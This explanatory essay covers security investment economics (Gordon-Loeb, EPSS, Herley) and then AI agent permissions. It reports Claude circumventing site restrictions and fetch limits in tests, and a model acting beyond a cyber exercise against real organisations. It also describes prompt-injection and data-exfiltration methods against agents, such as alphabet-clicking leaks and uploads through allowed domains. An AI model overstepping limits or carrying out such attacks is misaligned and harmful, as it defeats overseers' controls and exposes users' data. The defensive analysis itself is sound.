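In the model, extra spending to protect very exposed information is sometimes not worth the cost. Gordon and Loeb also considered the formula S = v^(az + 1), which makes such information expensive to protect. With L = $400,000 and the same a, extra spending is worthwhile only if v is between about 0.1 and 0.7. Their example of very exposed information is a company's plan to sell one of its businesses. So many people may know about the plan that watching them all would cost more than it saved.

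### The 37% limit

Gordon and Loeb proved that the best amount of extra spending is always less than vL/e, or about 37% of the expected loss, for the power formula and for any formula of the form v/(az + 1)^b with b at least 1. In the example, this limit is about $184,000. Because b = 1 in the example, a tighter limit of 25%, or $125,000, also applies, and the best amount of $123,600 is close to it.

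The 37% is a ceiling, and the best amount to spend may be far lower. It is a share of the expected loss, not of the value of the information, and it covers only spending on top of existing defences.

Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, proved the limit for every log-convex breach function, meaning one where each dollar removes no larger a share of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. For example, if the first $100,000 halves the risk, the next $100,000 can at most halve it again. Yuliy Baryshnikov independently proved the same result, according to *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022).

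The proof is short. Let E be the expected loss that remains at the best spending z. The last dollar saves one dollar, which is a share 1/E of the remaining loss. Every earlier dollar removed at least that share, so the expected loss was originally at least E × e^(z/E). Writing r for z/E gives

z / (vL) ≤ r × e^(−r),

and the right-hand side is never more than 1/e, which it reaches when r = 1.

Lelarge also gives a reason to expect log-convexity. If protections work independently, each one multiplies the chance of a breach by some factor. A firm then has a log-convex breach function if it buys the most cost-effective protections first and can buy them in small enough pieces.

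But some protections don't work this way. Suppose a firm expects to lose $500,000 from the theft of one of its 490 laptops, all equally likely to be stolen, and can make each laptop's data unreadable to a thief for $1,000. Protecting each laptop reduces the expected loss by about $1,020, however many are already protected, so the firm should protect them all. That costs $490,000, or 98% of the expected loss.

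Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* constructs smooth functions with a similar effect. Some meet all of Gordon and Loeb's original conditions and require spending almost 50% of the expected loss. By dropping one technical condition about how smoothly the curve bends, Willemson could bring the required spending as close to 100% as he liked. Kjell Hausken had already found counterexamples that depart further from the original model. In *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a 2016 paper with Lei Zhou, Gordon and Loeb accepted that the 37% rule does not always hold.

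### Uncertain estimates and ruinous losses

Gordon and Loeb admit that there is no simple procedure for finding the probabilities their model needs. Choosing a formula is also a problem, since Willemson sees no reason to think that either of theirs describes a real case. With the example's numbers, both formulas give a 50% chance of a successful attack without extra spending and a 25% chance after spending $100,000. A firm that had measured only those two points couldn't tell which formula was right, yet the recommended spending is $123,600 under the fraction formula and about $179,300 under the power formula.

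Using the wrong formula would cost the firm only about $11,000 or $12,000 more than necessary, because total cost changes slowly near its minimum. A bad estimate of the potential loss, L, can cost far more. If L is really $100,000, the firm should spend nothing extra, because the first dollar would save only 50 cents. If L is really $10 million, the firm should spend about $607,000, and stopping at $123,600 would raise its total cost by more than $1 million.

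Averages also leave out the timing of attacks. Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, point out that attacks often come in bursts, for example after someone discovers a flaw. In their model, each attack makes others more likely for a while. One simulation has a base rate of 27 attacks per unit of time, and each attack directly triggers 0.6 more on average. Those trigger others in turn, so the long-run average is 27 / (1 − 0.6), or 67.5 attacks per unit of time.

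A firm in this model does significantly better by raising spending after an attack than by following a fixed plan. But Callegaro and colleagues had to assume that attacks in a burst do no more damage than isolated ones. They think this may be false, but there isn't enough public data on losses to replace the assumption.

A single large loss may also close a firm before it can benefit from a good average. The clinic's ransomware risk costs $40,000 a year on average, but if the clinic has savings of $1 million, one attack could close it. Gordon and Loeb assume that a firm cares only about average costs, and they exclude catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets. They expect a firm that dislikes risk to spend more. The clinic might sensibly pay $60,000 a year for insurance against the attack, even though that is $20,000 more than its average annual loss.

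### Losses that fall on other people

A decision can impose costs on other people, which economists call externalities. Suppose a breach in the Gordon-Loeb example costs the firm's customers another $2 million, perhaps through identity theft. The firm still minimizes its own expected costs by spending $123,600, because it doesn't bear the customers' losses. Spending about $287,300 would minimize the combined expected costs of the firm and its customers, and would lower the chance of a breach from 22% to 13%. Those combined costs are about $120,000 higher when the firm spends the smaller amount.

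If the firm had to compensate its customers in full, it would choose the $287,300 out of self-interest. This is the reasoning behind Dan Geer's liability proposal. Liability works less well when victims can't tell whose breach harmed them, or when the firm would go bankrupt before paying.

An infected computer can infect others connected to it, so someone who protects a computer also protects strangers, who pay nothing for the benefit. In Lelarge's model, self-interested users always spend less on security than would be best for society as a whole.

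People's choices also affect each other's incentives. Sometimes a user whose neighbours are all protected faces so little danger that protection is no longer worth buying. In other cases protection becomes more valuable as more people have it, so everyone may wait for others to buy it first, even though they would all be better off if everyone did.

### An official who signs for the risk

Some harms, such as the exposure of a witness's address, are hard to put a price on. NIST's Risk Management Framework, which US federal agencies use, doesn't require agencies to price them. In the 2018 version, an agency rates the potential harm from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability as low, moderate or high. It then chooses security measures to match, installs them and has an assessor check whether they work.

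A senior manager called the authorising official then decides whether the agency may run the system. The official receives the security plan, the assessor's findings and a list of remaining weaknesses with repair dates. Staff can prepare the decision, but only the official can accept the risk. For example, if a benefits office plans to repair a weak login page in 90 days, the official can accept the risk until then, demand extra monitoring in the meantime, or refuse to authorise the system. Afterwards the agency keeps monitoring the system, because new flaws or a new use may change the risk.

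The framework doesn't define a level of risk that every agency should accept. Its main advantage is accountability, since a known weakness can't stay in place merely because nobody made a decision about it. But the official who accepts the risk may also be responsible for the programme that needs the system, and the people whose records the system holds could be harmed by a breach but have no say in the decision.

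Private companies can choose their own procedures. For *Identifying How Firms Manage Cybersecurity Investment* (2016), Tyler Moore, Scott Dynes and Frederick Chang interviewed 40 security executives and managers. Most used frameworks of recommended practices to help set priorities, and few relied on calculations of financial return. This approach is closer to the diligence Donn Parker recommended than to the Gordon-Loeb model.

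More recent evidence shows more about how much companies spend than about how they choose. Callegaro and colleagues report that in a 2025 survey of industrial cybersecurity by the SANS Institute, a training organisation, 55% of respondents reported substantial budget increases over the previous two years. The increases could mean that companies had been spending too little, that the danger had grown, or that managers were following their competitors.

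### Which flaws to repair first

Most organisations can't repair every known flaw at once, even with a generous budget. Software makers and researchers published more than 40,000 new flaws in 2024. Many organisations have ranked flaws by CVSS, a severity score from 0 to 10, but it mostly measures how much damage a flaw could do, and attackers never use most of the high-scoring flaws.

Since November 2021 CISA has kept a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. CISA's original order gave federal civilian agencies two weeks to repair most newly listed flaws and six months for those with CVE numbers from before 2021. The catalogue is a good guide to which flaws are urgent, but CISA adds a flaw only after somebody has been attacked.

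The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is meant to identify dangerous flaws earlier by estimating the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw somewhere in the next 30 days. FIRST, the association of security teams that publishes the scores, compared two repair rules on about 139,000 flaws, using the attacks it recorded in the 30 days after 1 October 2023.

| Rule | Share of all flaws to repair | Share of exploited flaws repaired | Share of repairs that were for exploited flaws |
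|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS of 7 or more | 57.4% | 82.2% | 4.0% |
| EPSS of 10% or more | 2.7% | 63.2% | 65.2% |

The EPSS rule needed about a twentieth as much work as the severity rule, but it missed 37% of the exploited flaws, compared with 18% for the severity rule. An organisation that could repair 57% of all flaws would be safer following the severity rule, but one that can repair only a few percent would do much better with EPSS.

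An EPSS score is also only part of a risk estimate, because it doesn't account for what the affected computer does. Suppose a flaw in a lobby display has a score of 40% and could cost $500, while a flaw in the payroll server has a score of 2% and could cost $200,000. If attackers exploiting either flaw would be equally likely to hit the organisation, it should repair the payroll server first, since 2% of $200,000 is $4,000 and 40% of $500 is $200.

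EPSS scores may be less reliable now than in 2023. EPSS is trained on past attacks, and attackers left many flaws unused partly because writing an exploit took skilled work. AI models that can write exploits, such as GPT-6 Cyber, could make those flaws worth attacking before the scores reflect the change.

### The cost of users' time

Organisations also decide how much effort to demand from users, usually without paying for it. Herley argued in 2009 that people are often right to ignore security advice once that effort is counted. He estimated American phishing losses at $60 million a year, or about 33 cents for each of 180 million adults online. At the minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, 33 cents paid for less than three minutes of effort a year.

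Checking web addresses for a minute a day takes about six hours a year. Herley valued users' time at twice the minimum wage, which made the total cost $15.9 billion a year.

Phishing also wastes its victims' time. Herley estimated that 0.37% of users fell for phishing each year and that each victim spent ten hours sorting out the damage. That averages 2.2 minutes per user per year, while following the advice takes 365 minutes, 164 times as long. At the same hourly value, the victims' time was worth $96 million. Banks usually refunded stolen money, so users had even less to gain from the advice.

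Herley proposes giving users a piece of advice only if

cost of following it < Δp × H,

where Δp is the reduction in a user's chance of becoming a victim and H is the harm to a victim. By this test, advice that halved the risk of phishing would be worth 67 seconds of each user's time per year, counting only the time victims lose. The test also exposes an externality that the Gordon-Loeb model leaves out. A company that writes password rules doesn't pay for its customers' time, so it may spend too little of its own money on security and too much of their effort.

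Florêncio, Herley and van Oorschot (2014), in *Password Portfolios and the Finite-Effort User*, applied the same reasoning to people with many accounts. They looked for the way to manage passwords that minimises losses and effort together. They found that a strategy that rules out weak passwords or reuse is not the best, and worked out how to group accounts that share a password.

An invented example shows why reusing some passwords can be sensible. Suppose a person has 95 unimportant accounts, such as old forum logins. Each has a 2% chance per year of leaking its password, and a break-in to any one account would do 10 cents' worth of harm. If all 95 share a password and attackers try every leaked password everywhere, they have an 85% chance per year of getting into all of them, for an expected loss of about $8 a year. Separate passwords would reduce the expected loss to 19 cents a year.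 At the minimum wage, the saving pays for about 42 seconds a year on each of the 94 extra passwords, which is very little time to learn and remember a random one.

The answer changes if the person also uses the shared password for a bank account. If a thief could take $5,000 that the bank wouldn't refund, sharing the password would add about $4,300 a year to the expected loss. The bank account should have its own password. So should the email account, because anyone who controls it can often reset the passwords for other accounts. People who use a password manager can have a separate password for every account with hardly any effort, so they have little reason to reuse one, even on a forum.

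## How people decide what an AI agent may touch

The Gordon-Loeb model and Herley's test both require an estimate of how often attacks succeed. Nobody has a reliable estimate for an AI agent that reads text from strangers, because the measured rates change whenever attackers find better methods. Instead, official bodies, developers and users have mostly asked what the agent could do if someone tricked it, and which permissions it should lose as a result.

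### Planning for deception

In a December 2025 article for the NCSC, David C doubts that anyone will ever fully stop prompt injection and advises developers to plan for the worst case, in which an attacker who controls the model can do as much damage as one with direct access to the agent's tools. The owner of the home computer could picture a stranger at the keyboard who can use only the assistant's tools. If the stranger could read every email and send anything to anyone, the assistant has too much access.

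The main protection should therefore be ordinary software that limits the agent's actions, whatever the model outputs. David C also recommends making the model more resistant to prompt injection, but warns against any product that claims to "stop" it. He also warns against filters that block known phrases, since attackers can reword an attack endlessly. Developers should also log failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several tries to succeed.

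David C thinks language models may be unsuitable for uses where the remaining risk is intolerable, but doesn't name those uses or set a threshold, so a bank or hospital has to decide for itself whether the risk is tolerable.

Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) started from much the same premise. Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can click and type in the user's accounts. The company wrote that prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", but it kept offering the agent and aimed to make attacks harder and more expensive. According to Fortune (2025), researchers had already manipulated the Atlas agent with a few words hidden in a Google Doc, and Brave, which makes a competing browser, had warned that all AI browsers are vulnerable.

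OpenAI trains a language model to find attacks on its agent by rewarding it for successful ones. The model tries each attack on a simulated copy of the agent, reads the agent's reasoning and revises the attack. In one case it wrote an email telling the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the resignation. OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent against attacks found this way and released it to all Atlas users.

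### Whether prompt injection is like a scam

The Decoder objects that the comparison with scams shifts responsibility onto users, because people can learn to recognise a scam but only OpenAI can repair its model. The point about responsibility is sound, and Matthew Green made the same one about Apple. The Decoder's claim that people can learn to spot scams is weaker, since phishing training barely lowered clicks at UC San Diego Health.

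Another objection is that one technique can work against every copy of a model. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) includes an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. The email was written as a follow-up to a meeting and said the assistant had full authorisation to retrieve employee profiles. In testing, it worked 50% of the time when the user made one particular request. An attacker could send this email to everyone who uses the same assistant, whereas a con artist may need a new story for each victim.

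Using copies of the same model also makes repairs easier, because OpenAI can replace the model for all its users at once, while a hospital can't retrain 20,000 employees overnight. The attacker has the advantage, and users bear the risk, until somebody discovers the technique, after which the defender has the advantage.

OpenAI's March 2026 article turns the comparison into a design rule. A company expects customers to lie to its support staff, so it limits the refunds staff can give. The article recommends putting the same controls on an agent as on a human employee in the same position. But an agent may need tighter limits. If clerks can refund up to $50 per customer, a liar costs the company at most $50, and a story that fools one clerk may not fool the next. If the same story works on an AI agent every time and 10,000 people use it, the company could lose up to $500,000, so it would also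 need a limit on total refunds.

### Two rules for combining permissions

Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", offers a rule of thumb that doesn't depend on how well a model resists attacks. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining three things in one agent:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or images an attacker could have written
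- the ability to communicate with the outside in a way that could carry data away

To steal data through an AI agent, an attacker needs a way to give the agent instructions, data worth stealing that the agent can access, and a way to get that data out. Removing any one of these prevents the theft, even if the agent follows every instruction it reads. Willison distrusts products that advertise catching 95% of attacks, because an attacker can look for one of the other 5%.

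Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) adapts this idea. Until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, Meta wants an agent to have at most two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, the agent should not work without supervision, such as a person who approves its actions.

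The main difference is that property C of the Rule of Two includes changing things. An email that makes an assistant delete the owner's photographs doesn't steal anything, so the lethal trifecta doesn't cover it, but the Rule of Two does. Neither rule covers an agent that makes a damaging mistake without any attacker, or one that gives its owner a false summary because of a planted instruction. Meta acknowledges both gaps and presents its rule as a supplement to least privilege.

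### One assistant with mail, web and files

If the assistant on the home computer can now read and send email, open web pages, and read and edit files, it has everything both rules warn about.

Taking away the assistant's access to the files would protect the tax returns but leave the trifecta in place, because the mailbox also contains private data and strangers can write to it. Willison's example is an email asking the assistant to forward the owner's password-reset messages and then delete them. Someone who received those messages could take over the owner's other accounts.

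Taking away only the ability to send email doesn't work either, because the assistant could still leak data through a web address, as in Dongol's example of Alice's account number.

| What the owner removes | Why the theft fails | What the owner loses |
|---|---|---|
| Mail from unapproved senders, and the open web | The attacker's text doesn't reach the model | Help with mail from new people, and web searches |
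| Files and the real mailbox | The assistant has nothing private to send | Nearly everything an email assistant is for |
| Sending mail and opening web addresses | The assistant can't pass on what it has read | Automatic replies, and looking things up while reading mail |

A list of approved senders protects less than it seems to, because a friend may forward a stranger's text or lose control of an account. For most owners, the best choice is probably to remove the assistant's ability to send mail and access the web. It could still summarise the mail, find a figure in the tax returns and draft a reply for the owner to send. Under the Rule of Two, it would also need approval to delete mail or edit files. If the owner wanted to let it do so without approval, an unplugged backup disk would limit the harm.

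The owner can get some of the lost functions back by searching the web in a second session that has no access to mail or files. If an email invites the owner to Lyon, the owner would have to type "trains to Lyon" into the web session. That is a small nuisance for one trip, but keeping the sessions separate rules out the assistant many people want, which would read the invitation, book the train and reply without further help.

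Meta also allows a one-way switch within a session. An agent could do research on the open web, then lose all outside communication before it opens private files. It may have picked up a malicious instruction on the web, but it can no longer send out the private data it reads.

### Ways out that developers missed

Willison considers outside communication the easiest of the three to remove without making an agent much less useful. But removing it completely is harder than it sounds. *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, a collection from his weblog, describes several agents whose developers had left them a way to communicate with the outside.

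Anthropic's chatbot Claude could open only web addresses that the user had typed, that its search tool had returned or that appeared as links on pages it had opened. This rule was meant to stop attackers from getting Claude to put private data into a web address. Ayush Paul got around it with a website that instructed Claude to find the user's profile by clicking through the alphabet, one letter at a time. The rule allowed each click because the links already existed, but the sequence of clicks spelled out the user's private details. A five-letter name took about five clicks. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on pages it fetches.

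Claude Cowork, a more general agent from Anthropic, could contact only a short list of internet domains. One was Anthropic's service for developers, where anyone with an account can store files. Researchers at PromptArmor wrote an injection that included the attacker's access key, so the agent uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account. As in the Hugging Face incident, the attack went through a service on the permitted list.

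Without approval, Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send email only to the user's own inbox, but even those messages could leak links to the user's files. A message could include an image stored on an outside server, and when the user opened the message, the request for the image sent that server the links.

These faults were in the rules around the model. Once developers know about such a fault, they can close that route completely, but nobody knows how to make a model ignore every malicious instruction. Relying on a list of permitted addresses is therefore still better than relying on the model's judgement, as long as someone checks what each address lets a stranger do.

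In June 2026 OpenAI began to offer a ChatGPT setting called Lockdown Mode, which is unrelated to Apple's feature of the same name. It limits the outgoing requests that could carry data to an attacker. Malicious instructions can still get in and could make an answer wrong. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of security, said the setting was for people at higher risk because of who they are, what they work on or what data they handle. Willison praised the design but inferred that ChatGPT's default settings don't reliably protect against a determined data thief. That inference is fair, since otherwise the setting would add little, but it doesn't show how often such thefts happen.

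### How often people just click yes

Meta and OpenAI rely on human approval for actions too risky for an agent to take alone. The best figures on how well this works come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, which traditionally asked before running a command.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests. Most commands are safe, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If one in 1,000 commands were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. In a more informative experiment, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and replaced one request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% when it came after 50 or more other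 requests.

Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a separate AI classifier checks each action and blocks those it considers harmful. The results overlapped like this:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode alone blocked 937 commands, or 89.0%. Having the testers review every command as well would have raised that to 943, or 89.6%, so for this kind of request, full human review adds almost nothing to the classifier.

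Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was about to make auto mode the default. The testers worked in a test environment, and people may be more careful when their own files are at stake. An email can also be easier to judge than a programmer's command, because the owner may recognise a wrong address immediately. But even if people in ordinary use caught three times the 13.6% of dangerous commands that the testers caught, human approval would still be a poor safeguard.

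Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point either turned off permission requests or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with those requests off.

People seem to pay more attention to larger questions. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. They may often do so because the plan is bad rather than dangerous, but they must at least be reading it. So an assistant might do better to ask one question about what it intends to do than 50 about individual steps. The question also has to include enough information for the user to judge it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends telling reviewers the proposed effect, what it would change and where any data would go. For example, "Send your 2025 tax return to an address you have never written to?" is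 easier to answer sensibly than "Allow the email tool?"

Anthropic makes a stronger claim for auto mode than for human approval. In an outside company's test, none of 720 prompt injections succeeded against three Claude models using auto mode. But the testers had tuned their attacks against an older model, not auto mode. An attacker who adapts to auto mode might do better, as adaptive attackers did against the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues tested.

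Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but it missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent tests. He also describes an attack that he thinks no version of auto mode could stop. A software package might contain instructions telling the agent to use a second package to download files before running its tests. The command looks routine, but the second package steals the data. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice makes sense if the reviews are rare enough that people take them seriously.

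### OpenClaw

Many users had given an agent all three permissions before anyone had figures like these. Peter Steinberger built OpenClaw, a free personal assistant that people install on their own computers and talk to through messaging apps. When it was two months old, it had more than 114,000 stars (public bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub. In early 2026, people found malicious add-ons for it and installations that strangers could reach over the internet, and some critics said nobody should use it.

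In May 2026, the documentation for the AI assistant OpenClaw called it "both a product and an experiment" and stated that no setup is "perfectly secure". The documentation advised users to decide deliberately who can talk to the assistant, where it may act and what it can touch. It also advised them to start with the smallest access that works and widen it as they gain confidence.

This is sensible advice, except that confidence is a poor reason to widen access, because a month without trouble may only mean that nobody has attacked. It would be safer for the user to give the assistant emails and web pages containing harmless planted instructions and see what it does. OpenAI's guide for companies likewise recommends testing with malicious instructions in the material an agent retrieves.

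By October, OpenClaw's *Security*, the main page of its security documentation, emphasized safe defaults more. On a normal installation, the program that connects the agent to messaging apps accepts connections only from the same computer. Exceptions include container images, ready-made packages that people often run on servers. These accept outside connections by default, and the documentation tells users to add a login to them. On most apps, an unknown person who writes to the assistant gets a pairing code, and the assistant doesn't process the message.

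These defaults address the exposed installations. A stranger who can give the agent orders directly doesn't need prompt injection. But a pairing code controls only who talks to the agent, not who wrote the web page or email that its owner asks it to read. By default, an agent with access to the messaging tool can also send messages to other conversations and apps, so a planted instruction may be able to make it do so unless the owner restricts that access.

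A malicious add-on is a different problem, because the user chooses to install it and it may get whatever access the agent has. OpenAI advises companies to choose add-ons their own staff have reviewed over "uncurated downloads", and notes that scanning an add-on doesn't replace knowing where it came from. Home users have no staff to review add-ons, so the practical equivalent is to install very few.

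Willison argues that software makers can't protect users who combine tools themselves, and that these users can stay safe only by avoiding the trifecta entirely. An OpenClaw assistant with access to its owner's main mailbox, files and the web clearly breaks that rule, so the rule supports the critics in the typical case. The worst outcome would be much milder if the owner ran the assistant on a spare computer with a new email account and no private files. An attacker might still use it to send spam, or to attack other devices on the home network if the owner hadn't separated it from them.

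### Anthropic's tests without the internet

Agents can also cause trouble without an attacker. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of action that the company had not intended:

- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have.
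- It worked around a restriction to get data that required a token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported two days later that Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal but had cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

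Avoiding the lethal trifecta would not have prevented these actions, because nobody was trying to steal data through the agent. The link-shortening case shows why a limit on web access has to be hard to get around even for an agent that no one has deceived. Removing the internet connection is cruder than improving each limit, but it also blocks workarounds that nobody has thought of, as long as the test environment has no other way out.

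The UK's AI Security Institute made a similar change after a more serious incident. It had given Claude Mythos 5 internet access during a hacking exercise, with the model's cyber safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer turns on internet access by default in its cyber tests.

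Testers can do without internet access more easily than most users can, because they can build imitation websites. A model may behave differently on these, which could make the results a worse guide to its behaviour on real ones. An employee who uses an agent to find current prices needs real websites. Anthropic's decision covered its evaluations, even though some of the unintended actions had happened during ordinary internal use.

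A business that serves the public may find it cheaper to switch off a misbehaving agent than to keep it running. The delivery company DPD switched off its customer-service chatbot in January 2024, after customers found that it would swear if they told it to. The chatbot was an embarrassment and people could do its job, so DPD had little reason to leave it on while looking for a fix.

Other companies give agents more freedom. Anthropic names four that use auto mode by default, including Garner Health, which turned it on for all 550 employees. At Adobe, agents build pricing pages for more than 90 countries, and engineers review the finished changes instead of each command. Gusto, a payroll company, adopted auto mode because constant approval requests were pushing its engineers to turn off the checks. Since then, auto mode has blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions. Anthropic chose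 these customers for an announcement, so their results don't show how often such arrangements go wrong.

If controls make legitimate work too difficult, people may turn to tools that nobody supervises. OpenAI warns about this risk of strict rules, and Gusto's experience illustrates it. If a company blocks every approved agent, its employees may install OpenClaw on their work laptops.
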